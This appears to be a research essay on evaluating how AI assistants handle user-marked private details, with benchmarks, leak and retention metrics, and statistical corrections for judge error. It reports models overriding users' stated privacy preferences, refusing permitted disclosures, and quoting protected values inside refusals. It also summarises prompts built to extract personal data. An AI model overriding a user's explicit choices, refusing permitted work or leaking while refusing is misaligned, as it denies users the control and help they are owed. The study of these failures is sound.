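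People have reasons to exclude a provider from receiving their information. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, notes that these conversations lack the legal confidentiality of clinical care and that courts can subpoena them. One participant used Claude for almost everything related to mental health because of ChatGPT's reputation and what they saw as Anthropic's better privacy protections. The participant expressed this recipient-specific preference by choosing a company.

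Other companies may receive the text too. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with the data that third parties received. The policies of Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark each named some third parties but left out Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that was receiving readable conversation text. A user willing to share something with one of these providers could not have learned from its policy that Clarity would receive it too.

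Zheng and colleagues instead give the agent a single policy for all outside parties, because they think separate rules for each would not scale. That concern is fair, since few people would want to write a rule for every clinic and airline. However, some of their policies still depend on the recipient, such as sharing medications only if a clinician asks. These policies name roles rather than individuals, which keeps the list short.

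*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark that examines what agents look up as well as what they disclose, includes 44 cases with markers of this sort. Each marker has a banner that restricts the information to one role and a prohibition that names a party who must not receive it. A banner such as "Only my doctor may know" excludes everybody else, including the human resources department and, read literally, the provider. A prohibition such as "My manager must not find out" excludes only the manager, so the norm still applies to human resources. The allow-sets in PrivacyBench work like banners, and Maya's mark is a prohibition. Most people probably phrase their wishes as prohibitions, but these leave more for the evaluator to decide.

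The recipients of a text are all the people who will see it, not just the person it addresses. Staab and colleagues found that agents often leaked information through calendar descriptions and group threads. If Maya's assistant wrote "depression clinic" in a calendar that her manager can open, it would violate her mark without sending the manager anything.

The survey by Tran and colleagues, which found no detectable effect of the recipient, is little evidence against this, because it described none of the recipients as someone the user knew. Nissenbaum gives a case in which people did care about the recipient. When Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered, the public was angry that the firm had bypassed consent and that a political consultancy had the data at all.

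### What an authorisation covers

Maya told the assistant that it could mention her appointment to her manager in a request for Thursdays off. If the assistant later writes to the same manager about a late project, that permission does not apply. The appointment is unmarked for the new purpose rather than protected, but mentioning it in an email about deadlines would probably still violate the norm. A message to a colleague who might cover her Thursdays would need a separate verdict, because the colleague is a different recipient.

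*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) makes the same point about agents that use outside tools. Permission to read a user's postal address does not allow an agent to pass it to every tool it uses. The address belongs in a request to arrange a delivery but not in a question to product support. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, sending accurate data to the wrong recipient, for the wrong purpose or against someone's consent can violate privacy even if nothing has leaked in the information-theoretic sense.

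An authorisation also permits disclosure without requiring it. "You can tell him that" allows the assistant to mention the appointment, whereas "tell him that" would require it. An email that said only that Maya has a regular commitment on Thursdays would break neither of her marks. It might still be a worse email, because a manager is more likely to rearrange a week around a medical appointment than around an unexplained commitment. In that case, leaving out the appointment counts as over-removal, but if he would agree either way, it is just discretion.

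The standard should be stricter for a program that is only meant to remove protected details, because its task doesn't require changing the authorised ones. Li and colleagues compared their method with several that rewrite a user's whole profile. To match its protection, those methods had to discard most of the facts the user had agreed to share. They kept at most 18 per cent, while the new method kept 89 per cent. Measuring only leaks would not have shown this difference.

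### Preferences and norms

The first objection to relying on marks comes from contextual integrity theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to treating survey answers as norms, and they criticise work that reduces contextual integrity to enforcing consent. Ganesh and colleagues also worry that users' preferences may miss the collective and ethical side of privacy. Marks are preferences too, so an evaluator who follows them could be measuring obedience to users rather than privacy.

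This is a good objection to surveys, but Maya's mark has a different role. Consent and confidentiality are transmission principles in Nissenbaum's theory, so many norms already depend on what a particular person has said. Nissenbaum mentions the anger people feel when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage. Friends may discuss such things if the person doesn't mind, so nobody can apply the norm without knowing whether they do. The norm in her mortgage example likewise depends on a signed waiver, which expresses one applicant's wishes. The evaluator learns a fact about the flow from Maya's mark and uses the norm to decide how much that fact matters.

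The user's wishes do not necessarily prevail. Nissenbaum notes that consent may be necessary, sufficient or both, and that the person who must give it is not always the person the information is about. She cites an American health-privacy rule under which patients may see their own psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's approval. If Maya were a pilot whose employer required her to report depression, her wish for secrecy would not cancel that duty. But the duty would be hers, so an assistant that disclosed the illness in her request for Thursdays off would still have leaked it. The assistant could decline to help her hide the illness and still tell no one about it.

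The objection does limit what an evaluator can claim. When an evaluator bases the verdict on the user's marks, the evidence supports the finding that the assistant followed those marks, but not the broader finding that it respected privacy.

### Users who misjudge the risk

Marks depend on how well users understand what their text reveals, and that understanding is often poor. In *Beyond PII* (2025), researchers showed people snippets of text and asked which personal attributes a language model could infer from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance. Someone who predicts inferences this poorly will leave risky details unmarked and authorise others without realising what they reveal. Better information may not help much. *Engagement-Optimized Care* reports that participants who knew more about how companies handle chat data were not reliably more concerned or more careful.

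However, the study tested whether people can tell what a text reveals, while a mark such as Maya's depends mainly on knowing whom she wants to keep something from, and why. She may not realise that a weekly appointment hints at a long-term illness, but she is a better judge than any model of what her manager would do with the news. Models are not obviously safer judges in general, since Yi and colleagues more than halved one model's approvals of proper disclosures by asking it to consider privacy norms.

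If Maya protects too much by mistake, she gets a vaguer email, but if she authorises too much, her manager learns something for good. This is a reason for an assistant to read authorisations narrowly, as covering what the user said and not everything that follows from it, and to warn her before it uses a risky permission. It doesn't justify ignoring her marks without telling her. Li and colleagues' program comes close to doing that. When a shared occupation would reveal a withheld work history, the program can blur the occupation as well, turning "cultural project manager" into "managers". The user may have wanted this, but it overrides an explicit choice, so she ought to know about it.

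### Facts about other people

The last objection is that users cannot waive other people's privacy. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that people often tell chatbots sensitive things about others as well as themselves, for example when they want help with an email.

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice the other people involved when information is shared. IDP stands for interdependent privacy, where one person's privacy depends on what somebody else shares, such as a group photo or a contact list. The researchers had a language model rewrite cases from PrivacyLens so that the information concerned at least two people. The final set has 97 short stories, each with a vague instruction to share something. Each story originally ended with a sentence stating what the sharing would reveal about the others,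 but the researchers withheld that sentence from the tested models.

Eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families answered nine questions, each put in five wordings. Seven questions were about the facts of the case, such as who the sender was, who else the information concerned and what it would reveal about them. The eighth was whether the information belonged to several people jointly, and the ninth was whether sharing it would be appropriate. Two LLM judges marked the answers separately.

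Six of the eight models scored above 90 per cent on joint ownership. Scores were lower for identifying the other people involved, with the larger Llama best at about 80 per cent and no other model above 74. On whether to share, the two largest Qwen models were right in 91 to 96 per cent of cases, the two Llama models in roughly 75 per cent, and the three smallest Qwen models in 60 to 71 per cent. The two largest Qwen models were therefore much more reliable at rejecting the sharing than at identifying the people it would expose, which they did in only 61 to 73 per cent of cases.

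These scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer about joint ownership was always "yes" and the correct answer about sharing was always "no". A model that refused every request to share would have scored 100 per cent on the sharing question without any judgement. The smallest model scored 3.7 per cent on the ownership question and about 65 per cent on the sharing question, which could reflect little more than a leaning towards "no". Hussain and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested what models say about sharing, not what they do when they have tools. The models date from 2024, and no story had a user who explicitly authorised the disclosure. The benchmark suggests that a model may need prompting to consider who else is involved, but it can't show whether the model would then allow sharing in the many cases where it is harmless.

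The message "My brother is in hospital, so I need Thursday off" tells an employer about a relative's health, but few people would call it a privacy violation. Users would struggle to write about their own lives if they needed consent for every mention of another person.

The objection is right about authorisation, however, which is why the second question in the procedure applies only to details about the user. Maya can mark her brother's debts as protected from anyone, since withholding them will rarely harm him. If she authorises their disclosure, her brother may still object, so the evaluator still has to apply the norm. Suppose she had written "you can tell him about my brother's debts". Her manager has never met her brother and the email doesn't name him, so a brief mention would probably be acceptable now that she wants to give the debts as her reason. If her brother worked for the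 same manager, the assistant should leave the debts out or ask Maya whether her brother had agreed.

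## Finding out what a user wants protected

Maya wrote her marks into the prompt, but many users don't. A system can learn what a user wants protected in three ways: the user marks passages or states a rule, the system asks, or the system predicts the answer from the user's past choices.

| Method | Burden on the user | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or stating a rule | Thinking in advance about each detail and recipient | Missing a risky detail, or wording a rule too broadly |
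| Answering questions | An interruption for each unclear detail | Saying yes without considering the question |
| Letting the system predict | Little at the time, but the system needs a record of past decisions | Applying an old choice to a case the user sees differently |

### Marking and asking

Maya wrote her marks in two short sentences, but she had to realise beforehand that the email might mention her depression. A standing rule such as "never tell anyone at work about my health" would save her from repeating herself, but it would also stop the assistant from mentioning the appointment, which she is happy for her manager to know about.

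People find privacy rules hard to write. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, describe an earlier attempt by members of their group to help users write them. It struggled because users were largely unaware of the risks, and the group found it hard to devise examples that made the risks obvious to them. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, also doubt that users can state their preferences explicitly.

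If the system asks, the user doesn't have to predict what will need protecting. The assistant could ask Maya, "May I tell your manager about your brother's debts?", and her answer would count as a mark because the question specifies the detail, the recipient and the purpose. But Flemings and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions cause "privacy fatigue", in which people stop paying attention and lose effective control of their data. Assistants also have a lot to ask about. According to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), they routinely encounter new types of data as people find new uses for them.

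To make the question easier, Guo and colleagues propose showing people several finished versions of a disclosure and asking which ones they would accept. Maya might not think of a rule about how much to reveal, but she could easily choose between "a medical appointment" and "treatment for depression".

### What people accept

The same group used this method to build the data set described in *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They chose 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens that its designers had classed as breaches of a privacy norm. A language model then wrote nine versions of each disclosure, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, somebody tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, who has survived violence by a partner. In the vaguest version, the person says only that "a friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine".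 In the most specific, they name Emily and her support centre, say where she jogs and mention her first therapy session.

The researchers recruited 169 people in the United States and assigned each of them one role, as the sender, subject or recipient of the information. Each participant rated eight to ten scenarios, answering yes or no when asked if they would feel comfortable with each version. Across 14,850 judgements, participants accepted 49.89 per cent of the disclosures, and the rate varied widely between versions.

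| Level of detail | No identifiers | Indirect identifiers | Named or directly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.76% | 56.91% | 36.73% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.64% | 51.03% | 33.33% |
| Very detailed | 55.94% | 44.42% | 29.21% |

Identifying the person reduced acceptance more than adding detail did. Adding a direct identifier to the vaguest version lowered acceptance by 37 points, while making the anonymous version very detailed lowered it by 18. This finding is of little use to Maya, because an email from her about her own Thursdays identifies her whatever she writes, so she can only change how much detail she includes.

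Participants also often disagreed. Two people with the same role and scenario gave the same answer for 59 per cent of the versions on average, compared with about 54 per cent if they had answered independently at the rates in the table. One person's answers in two different scenarios matched 64 per cent of the time, so even someone's own earlier choices are only a rough guide to their next one.

These results don't show that the norms were wrong. In 40 of the 60 scenarios the information was about someone other than the sender, and a sender's comfort with revealing a friend's secret doesn't make revealing it acceptable. The participants also judged invented situations in which they had nothing to lose.

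### Predicting from six scenarios

Guo and colleagues then tested whether 12 language models could predict a participant's answers. Each model saw up to six scenarios with the participant's nine answers to each, then predicted their nine answers for a new scenario. A user would have to give 54 answers to provide six examples, which is a lot to ask before the assistant becomes useful.

The history helped the stronger models most. With six examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 60.57 to 71.98 per cent, the largest gain. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, at 72.45 per cent, up from 61.87 without history. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, never reached 60 per cent. This is a problem for privacy, because using the most accurate models usually means sending a record of one's private choices to a provider.

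A simple program that approved the five versions most people accept and rejected the other four would be right about 62 per cent of the time, based on the rates in the table. GPT-5.4 did no better than that without history, and with history it still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

History also changed which mistakes the models made. Without it, GPT-5.4 approved the most detailed named version for 2 per cent of the people who had rejected it. With six examples, this rose to 10 per cent, but the model also became much better at recognising the people who had accepted that version. With history, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds on all nine versions.

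The researchers examined 433 cases in which a model with six examples got all nine answers wrong. In 261 of them, the participant had accepted every version and the model had rejected every one. The reverse happened in 64 cases, and the other 108 were mixed.

One cause was what the researchers call "norm-based override", in which a model puts a general norm above the user's own preference. In their example, a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4's output described the participant as broadly comfortable sharing other people's information, but it predicted nine refusals, citing coaches' professional duty of confidentiality. The participant had accepted all nine versions. GPT-5.4 also made the opposite mistake when it predicted that a participant would be happy to share any version of a fact about himself, and he rejected them all.

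The coach example shows why accurate prediction isn't enough. GPT-5.4 misjudged the participant, but an assistant that refused to send the message would arguably have been right, because the medical information belongs to the athlete. If Maya's assistant left out her own appointment for the same reason, that would be over-removal.

### When a model ignores a stated preference

Models can also override preferences the user has declared. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* found this in three small models, even though the prompt contained the user's policy for each profile field and told the model to give it the highest priority. When the policy allowed only the user's name, Gemma 3 4B still revealed 35 per cent of the fields it should have withheld. Qwen2.5 7B revealed about 2 per cent, but refused to give the name in 74 per cent of the cases where it should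 have given it.

The researchers also report a "policy ignorance ratio", which measures how often the policy leaves the model's behaviour unchanged for fields that the task needs but the user has denied. It averaged 74 per cent for Gemma and 51 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. The ratio can exaggerate the problem, because a model that refuses both with and without the policy counts as ignoring it, even though refusing is correct. The separate rates for wrongly sharing and wrongly withholding are easier to interpret.

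The researchers used a four-step method to make models follow the policy. It changes the activity of some attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different parts of a text.

1. They collect examples of three situations: the model should answer, it should refuse because the user's policy forbids the disclosure, or it should refuse because the task doesn't need the field.
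2. They train a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell these situations apart, and keep the heads that do this best.
3. They record the average activity of those heads when the model is given the correct answer or refusal.
4. For a new question, the selected heads vote on which situation it is. The program then replaces their activity with the average for the right kind of refusal, or nudges it towards answering.

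Under the name-only policy, this reduced Gemma's wrongful sharing from 35 to 10 per cent without making it withhold more. Qwen2.5 7B's wrongful refusals fell from 74 to 33 per cent. The method requires access to the model's internals, so Maya could not apply it to a hosted assistant, though the provider could. The tests used separate fields, such as a phone number or an allergy, which are easier to control than a story told in ordinary sentences. They also don't show how larger current models behave.

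### Deriving a decision from earlier ones

A system can also predict more cautiously by reusing an earlier choice only when the new decision follows from it. Flemings and colleagues built a program called ARIEL to do this. It describes each request by Nissenbaum's five parameters.

1. A language model studies the user's past decisions and ranks the possible values of each parameter from least to most risky. Data types run from least to most sensitive, for example, and recipients from most to least trusted. Where the past decisions give no guidance, the model relies on general norms.
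2. When a new request arrives, the program selects the past requests that differ from it in no more than one parameter.
3. The model places the two differing values on the relevant ranking.
4. Fixed rules compare them. Call the old request *R*′ and the new one *R*, and write *R* ≤ *R*′ if the new request is no riskier than the old one. An approval of *R*′ carries over to *R* if *R* ≤ *R*′, and a refusal carries over if *R*′ ≤ *R*. Otherwise the old decision settles nothing.
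5. Every decision that carries over counts as one vote, and the majority wins. If there are no votes or the vote is tied, the program asks the user.

Suppose a user once agreed to give a bank their full social security number to open an account. If the bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose, the program approves, because part of the number is less sensitive than the whole. If the user had agreed to share only part of the number, that would not have justified sharing all of it.

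Maya's permission to mention the appointment does not extend to the diagnosis, which is more sensitive. If the ranking shows that she trusts clients less than her manager, her refusal to let her manager know about the depression would also cover a client asking for the same reason. It would not determine whether a colleague she trusts more than her manager may know.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants (500 people) and one about student records (302 people). They treated 60 of each person's answers as past decisions and tried to predict another 10. They calculated separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for disclosures the person approved and disclosures the person rejected.

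Past decisions were much more useful than general norms. On the smart-home survey, GPT-5 scored 27.1 per cent for approved disclosures when it relied on general norms, and 79.0 per cent when it was given the person's 60 answers. ARIEL raised this to 87.4 per cent. On the student survey, ARIEL scored 84.8 per cent, compared with 74.4 for GPT-5 with the same past answers and the option to answer "undetermined". The paper calls this a 40.6 per cent reduction in error, because the gap to a perfect score fell from 25.6 points to 15.2.

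Much of that improvement came from leaving out hard cases. With GPT-5, ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 student requests and passed the rest back to the user, and the scores exclude those it passed back. On the same 1,603 requests, GPT-5 without the logic scored 82.0 per cent, only 2.8 points lower than ARIEL. Across the three large models and both surveys, the gap on matching requests ranged from 0.1 to 5.4 points. The logic added little accuracy, but it was good at identifying which decisions a system could safely make by itself. It also lets users see which earlier choice produced the decision. However, in the student survey, it would have interrupted users for nearly half of the requests.

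The researchers examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes. Ten came from a faulty ranking, often because a recipient such as "housemates" had appeared only once or twice in the person's history. Five came from putting a value in the wrong place, and five from people who contradicted themselves. One person had refused to share bank details for making transactions but accepted the same sharing when no purpose was stated. ARIEL cannot detect when somebody's preferences have changed, and it has no history to use for a new user.

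### When an assistant does the sharing

Past decisions may also mislead if the user made them while writing their own messages. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo and colleagues analysed the same ratings from 169 people as *CIDER*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The researchers had told about half of the participants that the sender's AI assistant would write and send the message automatically, and the rest that the sender would do it.

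Using an assistant did not significantly lower acceptance overall, but it made people more wary of identifiers. Among participants sharing information about themselves, acceptance of named versions fell by about 24 points at the two lower levels of detail. Recipients also became less willing to receive named versions, and when the information was about a third person, they became more willing to receive detailed anonymous ones. Among people whose information someone else was sharing, acceptance did not change significantly for any version.

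A system that learned from Maya's own emails could therefore overestimate what she would let it send for her. General facts about her would not help much either, because age, attitude to AI and scores on a need-for-privacy questionnaire did not predict overall acceptance, though people with a greater need for privacy reacted more strongly to identifiers. Guo and colleagues conclude that an AI should not decide what to disclose solely from a profile, past sharing or passive observation.

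*PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to infer privacy preferences from passive observation. Its program uses a person's old comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, to predict which of 14 privacy concerns that person will raise about a new story. It achieved an average F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.335 for a model given no information about the person. That is a real gain, but the people studied discuss such subjects in public, and predicting their concerns about data practices is different from predicting a decision about one email.

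### How users judge the finished answer

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good model can write a discreet message that almost anyone would accept, which might make it unnecessary to find out what each user wants protected. In *User Perceptions of Privacy and Helpfulness in LLM Responses to Privacy-Sensitive Scenarios*, GPT-5 wrote responses to 90 PrivacyLens scenarios under instructions to protect privacy, and 94 people rated five responses each.

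Participants rated responses as helpful 87 per cent of the time and as respecting their personal privacy preferences 83 per cent of the time. However, they often disagreed about the same response, with agreement of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One participant thought a message about a girl's difficulties at school shared only what was relevant, while another thought it revealed far too much. Both views are reasonable, and no single message could satisfy both people.

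The researchers also asked five language models to rate the responses. The models agreed with one another much more than people did, at 0.78, but they did not reliably predict people's ratings. On the privacy questions, their correlation with the average human rating ranged from 0.07 for Mistral 7B to 0.68 for GPT-5. In one scenario, Mistral reported no financial data in a conversation that contained a full set of credit card details. Asking several models about Maya's email might therefore produce a strong consensus without showing what she would accept.

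The participants read about invented people, so some of their disagreement may reflect how carefully they read or how they imagined the situation. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a well-designed default can replace asking users what they want protected.

### Why a prediction is not a declaration

The accuracy scores in *CIDER* count wrongly sharing a detail and wrongly withholding it as equally bad. Wrongly sharing is often worse for the user because it can't be undone, but withholding can be worse, for example when an assistant leaves an allergy out of a message to an emergency room.

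Let *p* be the probability that the user would accept a disclosure, *S* the harm of sharing it against their wishes, and *W* the harm of withholding it when they would have accepted. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*S* from sharing and *pW* from withholding, so sharing is better only if *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *W*). If wrongly sharing would be nine times as harmful as wrongly withholding, *p* must exceed 90 per cent, which is a high bar for models that are right about 72 per cent of the time. Asking the user is worthwhile when the interruption would do less harm than the expected harm of either sharing or withholding.

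Even a very accurate prediction would lack the authority of a declaration. In Nissenbaum's mortgage example, a bank that was 95 per cent sure the applicant would sign the waiver would still have no waiver. Similarly, Maya changes what her assistant may do by giving permission, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she would say if asked. She can also be held to her own words or take them back, but she may not know that a prediction exists.

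If the system has only predicted what the user wants done with a detail, an evaluator should therefore treat the detail as unmarked and apply the norm to it. The prediction can still help the assistant decide when to ask and when to be careful. If Maya's history suggests she would mind her manager knowing about her brother's debts, the assistant can leave them out without asking her, because the email works just as well without them. Even if her history suggests she wouldn't mind, the assistant doesn't have permission to mention them.

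## Measuring leaks and lost information

Once evaluators know which of Maya's details are protected and which are authorised, they have to check which ones the email discloses. With thousands of emails, they need a program to do this. Every method sometimes flags a detail that the text doesn't disclose (a false alarm) and sometimes overlooks one that it does (a miss).

### Matching a text against a detail

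The simplest way to detect a leak is to search the model's answer for the exact private string. This suits account numbers and other details with a fixed form, but it fails when the same value appears in a different format. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) placed invented personal data in legal and medical documents and asked models about them. One document contained the phone number 5374005643, but the model wrote it as 537-400-5643, so the search missed it. Exact search also raises false alarms when a word has more than one use. For example, a search for a woman called June also matches the month in "8 June 2025".

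Some simple rules help with both problems. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tests tools that replace personal data with placeholders. The test allows up to three spaces, hyphens, dots or slashes between the characters of a number. It counts a first name as leaked only if the name appears more often in the cleaned text than it did outside the personal data in the original. But rules like these can't detect paraphrases. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports on 200 hand-labelled outputs from agent systems, 100 of which disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching caught 88 of those 100, with no false alarms.

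Token coverage is more flexible, because it measures the share of a detail's words that reappear anywhere in the text. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, use it to train a program that rewrites prompts. For a text *a* and a detail *b*, the formula is

cov(*a*, *b*) = |*T*(*a*) ∩ *T*(*b*)| / |*T*(*b*)|

where *T* turns a text into its lower-case words and drops common ones such as "for". If the protected detail is "treatment for depression", two words remain. An email that says "I'm being treated for depression" contains only one of them, so its coverage is 1/2. Huang and colleagues require a coverage of 1, which would miss this obvious leak. A threshold of one half would catch it, but would also flag "treatment for a back injury". *GuardianAgentFlow* (2026), a system for protecting privacy on the web, uses one half but requires at least two matching words. Even full coverage can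 be a false alarm, since an email about "the treatment of workers in the Great Depression" contains both words.

Semantic similarity compares meanings instead of words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program calculates how close the two lists are. *GuardianAgentFlow* accepts a match at a cosine similarity of 0.4, where 1 is the highest possible score. Huang and colleagues combine a similarity score with token coverage and count a leak if either exceeds its threshold. This catches more leaks than one method alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both. "A medical appointment" is fairly close in meaning to "treatment for depression", so a low threshold could penalise Maya's assistant for mentioning the appointment, which she authorised. The program is likely to miss a leak when it scores a long email as a whole, because the harmless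 sentences dilute the one that leaks.

*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) leaves similarity scores out of its main results because they give credit for paraphrases. That is reasonable in a study of whether an attacker can recover a patient's exact text, but it would be wrong for Maya, whose manager would learn just as much from a paraphrase. *Contextual Candour* (2026), a study of how much detail models give to different readers, rejects both string matching and similarity scores because neither reliably separates a safe generalisation, such as "a health matter", from a subtle leak.

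The fourth method is an LLM judge, which reads the text and decides whether it discloses the detail. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, uses a judge because many of its sensitive facts are too general for a keyword search and because context can make a mention harmless. A judge needs precise instructions. In *PrivacyPeek*, for example, the judge counts a disclosure only if the text connects the sensitive fact to the person it is about. Paraphrases and partial identifiers count, but a wrong value, a general category or the label "confidential" alone does not.

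A judge can still read too much into a text. It might decide that "a medical appointment every Thursday" discloses depression, although people have weekly appointments for many reasons. Checking whether a recipient could work out the illness from permitted facts requires a separate test, such as the one in *InferPriv*. A judge can also miss a detail by focusing on the wrong part of the text, which happened repeatedly in *SSP-Bench*.

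### Comparing an exact search with a judge

Deniz and colleagues used both an exact search and an LLM judge to check answers from 24 models. Their 5,000 prompts were designed to extract personal data in six ways, such as by asking the model to summarise or paraphrase a document. The two methods' results matched on 94.3 per cent of the answers. Their rankings of the models were also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.862 (1 would mean identical rankings). On average, the search rated 33.4 per cent of a model's answers as safe, and the judge rated 35.2 per cent as safe.

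The search and the judge differed more on individual models than these averages show, and in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the safest model according to the search, with 53.9 per cent safe answers. Under the judge it fell to 44.4 per cent and sixth place, because it often reprinted the data in a new format, as with the phone number. The Qwen 3.5 models did better under the judge because they printed their reasoning before the answer, and the search found personal data there even when the final answer contained only placeholders. The smallest Qwen model's safe rate rose from 6.6 to 13.6 per cent.

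Deniz and colleagues describe the exact search as a lower bound on leakage, but on average it counted more leaks than the judge did. Whether the search or the judge was right about the Qwen models depends on who reads the reasoning. A mention of depression in the assistant's reasoning is a leak to Maya's manager only if he receives the whole output rather than just the finished email. In that case, the judge missed a leak. An evaluator can avoid this problem by first separating out the text each recipient will see.

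Two methods can also agree because both miss the same leak, so checking a sample by hand is a better test of accuracy. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, reports a hand check of 103 outputs that agreed with its judge on 94 to 96 per cent. That is good enough to tell a system that leaks often from one that rarely does. But if the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, it can't by itself measure a leak rate of 2 per cent, since most of the leaks it reports could be false alarms.

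*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for this. Let *p* be the share of texts that the judge flags, *q*₁ the share of real leaks that it catches, and *q*₀ the share of clean texts that it passes. The corrected leak rate is

(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of leaks, passes 95 per cent of clean texts and flags 8 per cent of emails. The corrected leak rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5 per cent, less than half the flagged rate. The evaluator has to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from texts that people have labelled, so a small sample makes the corrected rate uncertain.

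### Refusals that disclose

Refusals need to be read before they are counted as safe, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) shows. The paper studies agents that handle trade documents with protected fields, such as the names of the exporter and the buyer's side. One experiment gave nine model configurations 20 tasks designed to extract a protected value, and repeated each task five times. The model already had the value in its context, and written instructions were the only protection.

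Of the 895 trials that counted, 52 ended with the protected value in the final answer. In 27 of those, the model refused the request but quoted the value in its refusal. In the other 25, it complied. An evaluator who treated every refusal as safe would have reported a leak rate of 2.8 per cent instead of 5.8 per cent. The leaks were concentrated in a few of the nine configurations, and three never leaked, so other models may have a very different share of leaking refusals.

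Suppose Maya's manager writes back to ask what the appointment is for, and the assistant answers that it can't discuss her treatment for depression. This refusal reveals what the appointment is for. *PrivacyPeek* sensibly counts a refusal as safe only if it repeats nothing beyond what the question already contained. If the manager had asked whether Maya was depressed, the reply "I can't discuss whether she is depressed" would give him no new information.

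### Three rates

After matching every detail, an evaluator can calculate three rates for a set of prompts.

- The **leak rate per protected detail** is the number of protected details disclosed, divided by the number of protected details in the prompts.
- The **share of prompts with any leak** is the number of prompts for which the output discloses at least one protected detail, divided by the number of prompts.
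- The **retention rate** is the number of authorised details that the outputs keep, divided by the number of authorised details in the prompts.

Huang and colleagues report versions of all three, but they sort details by whether the task needs them rather than by what the user has said. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports the two leak rates and the share of tasks completed. All of these rates count a detail as either disclosed or not, whereas *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) also measures how far a partial disclosure narrows down the people it could describe.

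The denominator of a leak rate should include only details that could have leaked. In another of Lee and Lee's experiments, 29 of 134 cases contained no protected value, so the researchers left them out. Without a filter, the protected value reached the model in all 105 remaining cases. Including the other 29 would have lowered the rate from 100 to 78 per cent, although no more values would have been protected. *CanaryBench* (2026) does the same for summaries of groups of conversations. Its researchers planted marker strings in the conversations and counted only the strings whose group had a published summary. Of these 1,835 strings, 51 (2.8 per cent) leaked.

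Unmarked details, such as the debts of Maya's brother, need a separate leak rate because whether sharing them counts as a leak depends on a norm that people may dispute. An evaluator can exclude undecided cases from that rate and report how many there were.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on 100 prompts, each containing three protected and three authorised details. The task needs all the authorised details. System A discloses 10 per cent of the protected details and 40 per cent of the authorised ones. System B discloses 2 per cent of the protected details and 95 per cent of the authorised ones.

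| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Protected details disclosed | 30 of 300 (10%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Authorised details retained | 120 of 300 (40%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Personal details of either kind disclosed | 150 of 600 (25%) | 291 of 600 (48.5%) |
| Prompts with any leak, if details leak independently | 27.1% | 5.9% |

A leaks five times as many protected details as B and loses 180 authorised details, compared with B's 15. A metric that counts every disclosed personal detail as a leak still ranks A higher, with a score of 25 per cent against B's 48.5 per cent, but only because it counts 285 disclosures by B that the users had permitted.

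The last row uses the formula for repeated attempts at one message, with the number of details in place of the number of attempts. For B, the chance of at least one leak in a prompt is 1 − (1 − 0.02)³, or 5.9 per cent. For A, it is 1 − (1 − 0.1)³, or 27.1 per cent.

Real leaks are often not independent. B's six leaks could come from two prompts or from six, so the share of prompts with a leak could be 2 or 6 per cent. An evaluator should count the affected prompts directly instead of calculating the number from the rate per detail. Leaks may also cluster by task, which can make one overall rate a poor guide to any single task. In *SSP-Bench*, GPT-5 mini leaked nothing when the request looked like a database query, but leaked in 93.4 per cent of cases when asked to paraphrase a document.

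The share of prompts with a leak also rises with the number of details in each prompt. Beskorovainyi's British test documents contain about 26 personal values each. At B's rate of 2 per cent per value, about 41 per cent of these documents would leak something if leaks are independent. That is seven times the share for prompts with three protected details, so this share is comparable only between systems tested on the same prompts.

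### What no leaks can prove

Suppose a third system leaks none of the 300 protected details. Its true leak rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out rates above 1 per cent, but not lower ones. This limit is approximately 3/*n*.

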